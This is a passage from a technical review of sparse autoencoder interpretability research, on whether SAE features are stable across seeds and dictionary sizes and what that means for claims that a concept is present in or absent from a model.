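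The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. This is well above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in 768 dimensions, though a meta-SAE trained on random vectors would be a fairer baseline. But the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The network could also treat Einstein as a unit even though his direction is close to a sum of others, for example if a later layer responds to him specifically. The meta-SAE does not test for this, since it only describes the geometry of the dictionary.

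### Gaps in smaller dictionaries

A small dictionary has less room for combinations, but it leaves out some information. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Bussmann and Leask demonstrated this by adding each feature of a 1,536-feature SAE, one at a time, to a 768-feature SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The reconstruction error should fall if the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the sum will count it twice.

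They called a feature novel if its cosine with every feature in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7:

| Features from the larger SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Not novel | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so new information seems to account for about half of the improvement. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note".

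The features that were not novel could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE. Most of these swaps raised the error but reduced the number of active features. By adding novel features first and then swapping the rest, Bussmann and Leask could move step by step from one SAE to the other.

Leask and colleagues applied the method to eight GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a set of features that is both complete and atomic, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Their method separates novel features from others only approximately, since the cut-off of 0.7 was partly arbitrary and they lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma. They also did not test very large SAEs. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, so their claim is about what SAEs find.

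### Useful decompositions and shared subspaces

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features of an SAE are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a universal list of what the model uses. They see the search for features as dividing the space into useful categories, which researchers can divide further. Such a decomposition is enough for much of what people do with SAEs. For example, a feature that reliably detects legal citations is useful even if the next run divides legal text differently. The view also fits the evidence that larger dictionaries split old features and agree less between runs.

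The claim that no unique feature basis exists is better supported for SAEs than for the networks they are trained on. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to local minima in the SAE loss. If they are right, a correct set of features could exist, and better training might find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends that researchers report the stability of SAE features across seeds and present them as one valid approximate decomposition, a cautious wording that leaves open whether a unique basis exists.

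Song and colleagues reply that a pragmatic decomposition is much more useful to science when its parts are stable. The two views are compatible. A feature can be useful without being the only correct one, but researchers must be able to find it again to reuse someone else's explanation of it.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest treating the subspace, rather than the individual feature, as the unit. Their unstable features pointed in different directions in each run but lay in roughly the same subspace, so perhaps the network determines the subspace and the seed determines only how an SAE divides it. This idea is attractive for features such as days of the week. In comments under their post, Bussmann and Leask report that one weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE became separate features for single days in the 49,152-feature SAE, alongside others that covered several days. The original feature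 was close to the average of the single-day ones. It is hard to say which of these features is the correct unit, and using a subspace that contains them all would avoid having to choose.

The proposal works less well for unstable features in general. In GPT-2, these features spread over more than half of the dimensions, far too large a subspace to interpret as a single concept. Gerasimov and colleagues do not show that it divides into smaller subspaces with separate meanings, and they leave recovering individual features inside such subspaces to future work. In their artificial data, treating the shared plane as one unit would merge 20 distinct features.

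### Stable effects from unstable features

Features from different runs might also point in different directions but have similar effects on the network. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) report such a result in *PHYSSAE* for physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation partly by minimising how far their output is from satisfying it. For each of six equations, they trained three networks with different seeds. They trained three SAEs on every network, each with 512 features for a layer of 128 neurons.

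The SAEs trained on the same network hardly agreed. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.353, and only 1.5% of features exceeded 0.7. The nearest of 512 random directions to a given feature in 128 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.27, so most of that average could be due to chance.

To measure effects, Patil and colleagues found the feature whose activity correlated best with each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution. They subtracted that feature's contribution from the layer and recorded how the output changed at every point in space and time. Their score for causal localisation is the share of points that contains 80% of the change. The score averaged 32% for SAE features and 59% for principal components. They report that it varied by less than 0.05 across network seeds for four of the six equations, and conclude that localisation is a property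 of the network and not of any particular SAE.

The experiment does not establish that conclusion. Features varied across SAEs of one network, while localisation was stable across networks, so the two findings concern different seeds. The published procedure uses only the first of each network's three SAEs for interventions, so it cannot show whether the other two would give the same result. The spreads reported with the main results range from 0.11 to 0.33, much larger than 0.05, although they may include differences between physical quantities.

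Localisation could be stable across runs for a simpler reason. The layer studied feeds directly into a linear output, so the size of an intervention's effect at any point is the feature's coefficient there multiplied by a constant. A feature active at few points therefore has a localised effect whatever its direction, and the L1 penalty encourages such features in every run. For four of the six equations, the chosen features were on average less localised, by the paper's definition, than control features of similar strength. A better test would repeat the interventions with all three SAEs and compare where the effects occur as well as how concentrated they are.

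### Can an ensemble complete the list?

If single runs miss features, combining many runs may still not find them all. By the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose, the last of their nine runs still added about 11,500 features. The first run supplied all 32,768 of its features and each later one added at least 11,500, so the combined list had at least 124,000 entries, nearly four times the size of one dictionary. If their fitted curve is right, new runs would keep adding features indefinitely.

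This counts unmatched features rather than concepts. Suppose unstable features are more or less arbitrary directions in a 450-dimensional subspace. Such a subspace has room for more than $10^{60}$ directions, no two of which have a cosine above 0.7. New runs could then add entries to the list indefinitely without revealing anything new about the network. Some of the additions may still be real discoveries, but the count alone can't distinguish them from arbitrary directions.

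Pooling SAEs of different sizes has the same limitation. Bussmann and Leask started with a 768-feature SAE and worked through successively larger ones, adding each feature whose cosine similarity to every feature already in the pool was below 0.7, and then retrained the decoder. A pool of about 40,000 features reconstructed activations better than a single SAE with 98,304. However, pooling also made many more features active at once, with an L0 of 110 for a pool of 10,485 features, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. The extra features filled gaps, but the procedure gives no way to tell when the list is complete.

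A low reconstruction error cannot indicate this either, since a dictionary of composite features can also bring the error close to zero.

### Claims that a concept is present or absent

A claim that a concept is present can hold even when training runs disagree. If a feature is active on text about Einstein, and removing it makes the model worse at answering questions about him, then the feature's direction carries information about Einstein that the model uses, whether or not another SAE would divide the space in the same way.

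A feature needs more support than a plausible explanation, because SAEs trained on random networks also yield features that are easy to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends three tests: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. Failing the first test does not prove the feature irrelevant, since other features may represent the same concept. Finding the feature in other runs makes it less likely to be an accident of the seed, but does not show that the model treats the concept as a single unit.

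Claims that a feature is absent are much weaker. If a feature has probability $p$ of appearing in each run, the chance that $J$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^J$. If $p$ is 5%, nine runs will all miss the feature 63% of the time. With 96 runs this falls to 0.7%, but if $p$ is 1%, all 96 runs will still miss it 38% of the time.

Even these figures assume that the SAEs could learn the feature at all. More runs with the same settings do not help if every run misses the feature for the same reason, such as a small dictionary or a penalty that favours composite features. Rare concepts are especially likely to be missed in this way. Song and colleagues built artificial data with ten groups of 80 ground-truth features, in which the most common group occurred ten times as often as the rarest, and trained SAEs with room for only 80 features. The number of features an SAE used for a group was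 roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group would get about 38 features and the rarest one or two.

If researchers can name a concept in advance, testing whether a classifier can use the activations to tell examples with the concept from examples without it is better than searching a dictionary. This can reveal information that every SAE has missed, although a negative result would still depend on the classifier and the examples. It cannot help with concepts that nobody thought to test for, and showing that a model will never lie, as in Olah's example, would require ruling those out too.
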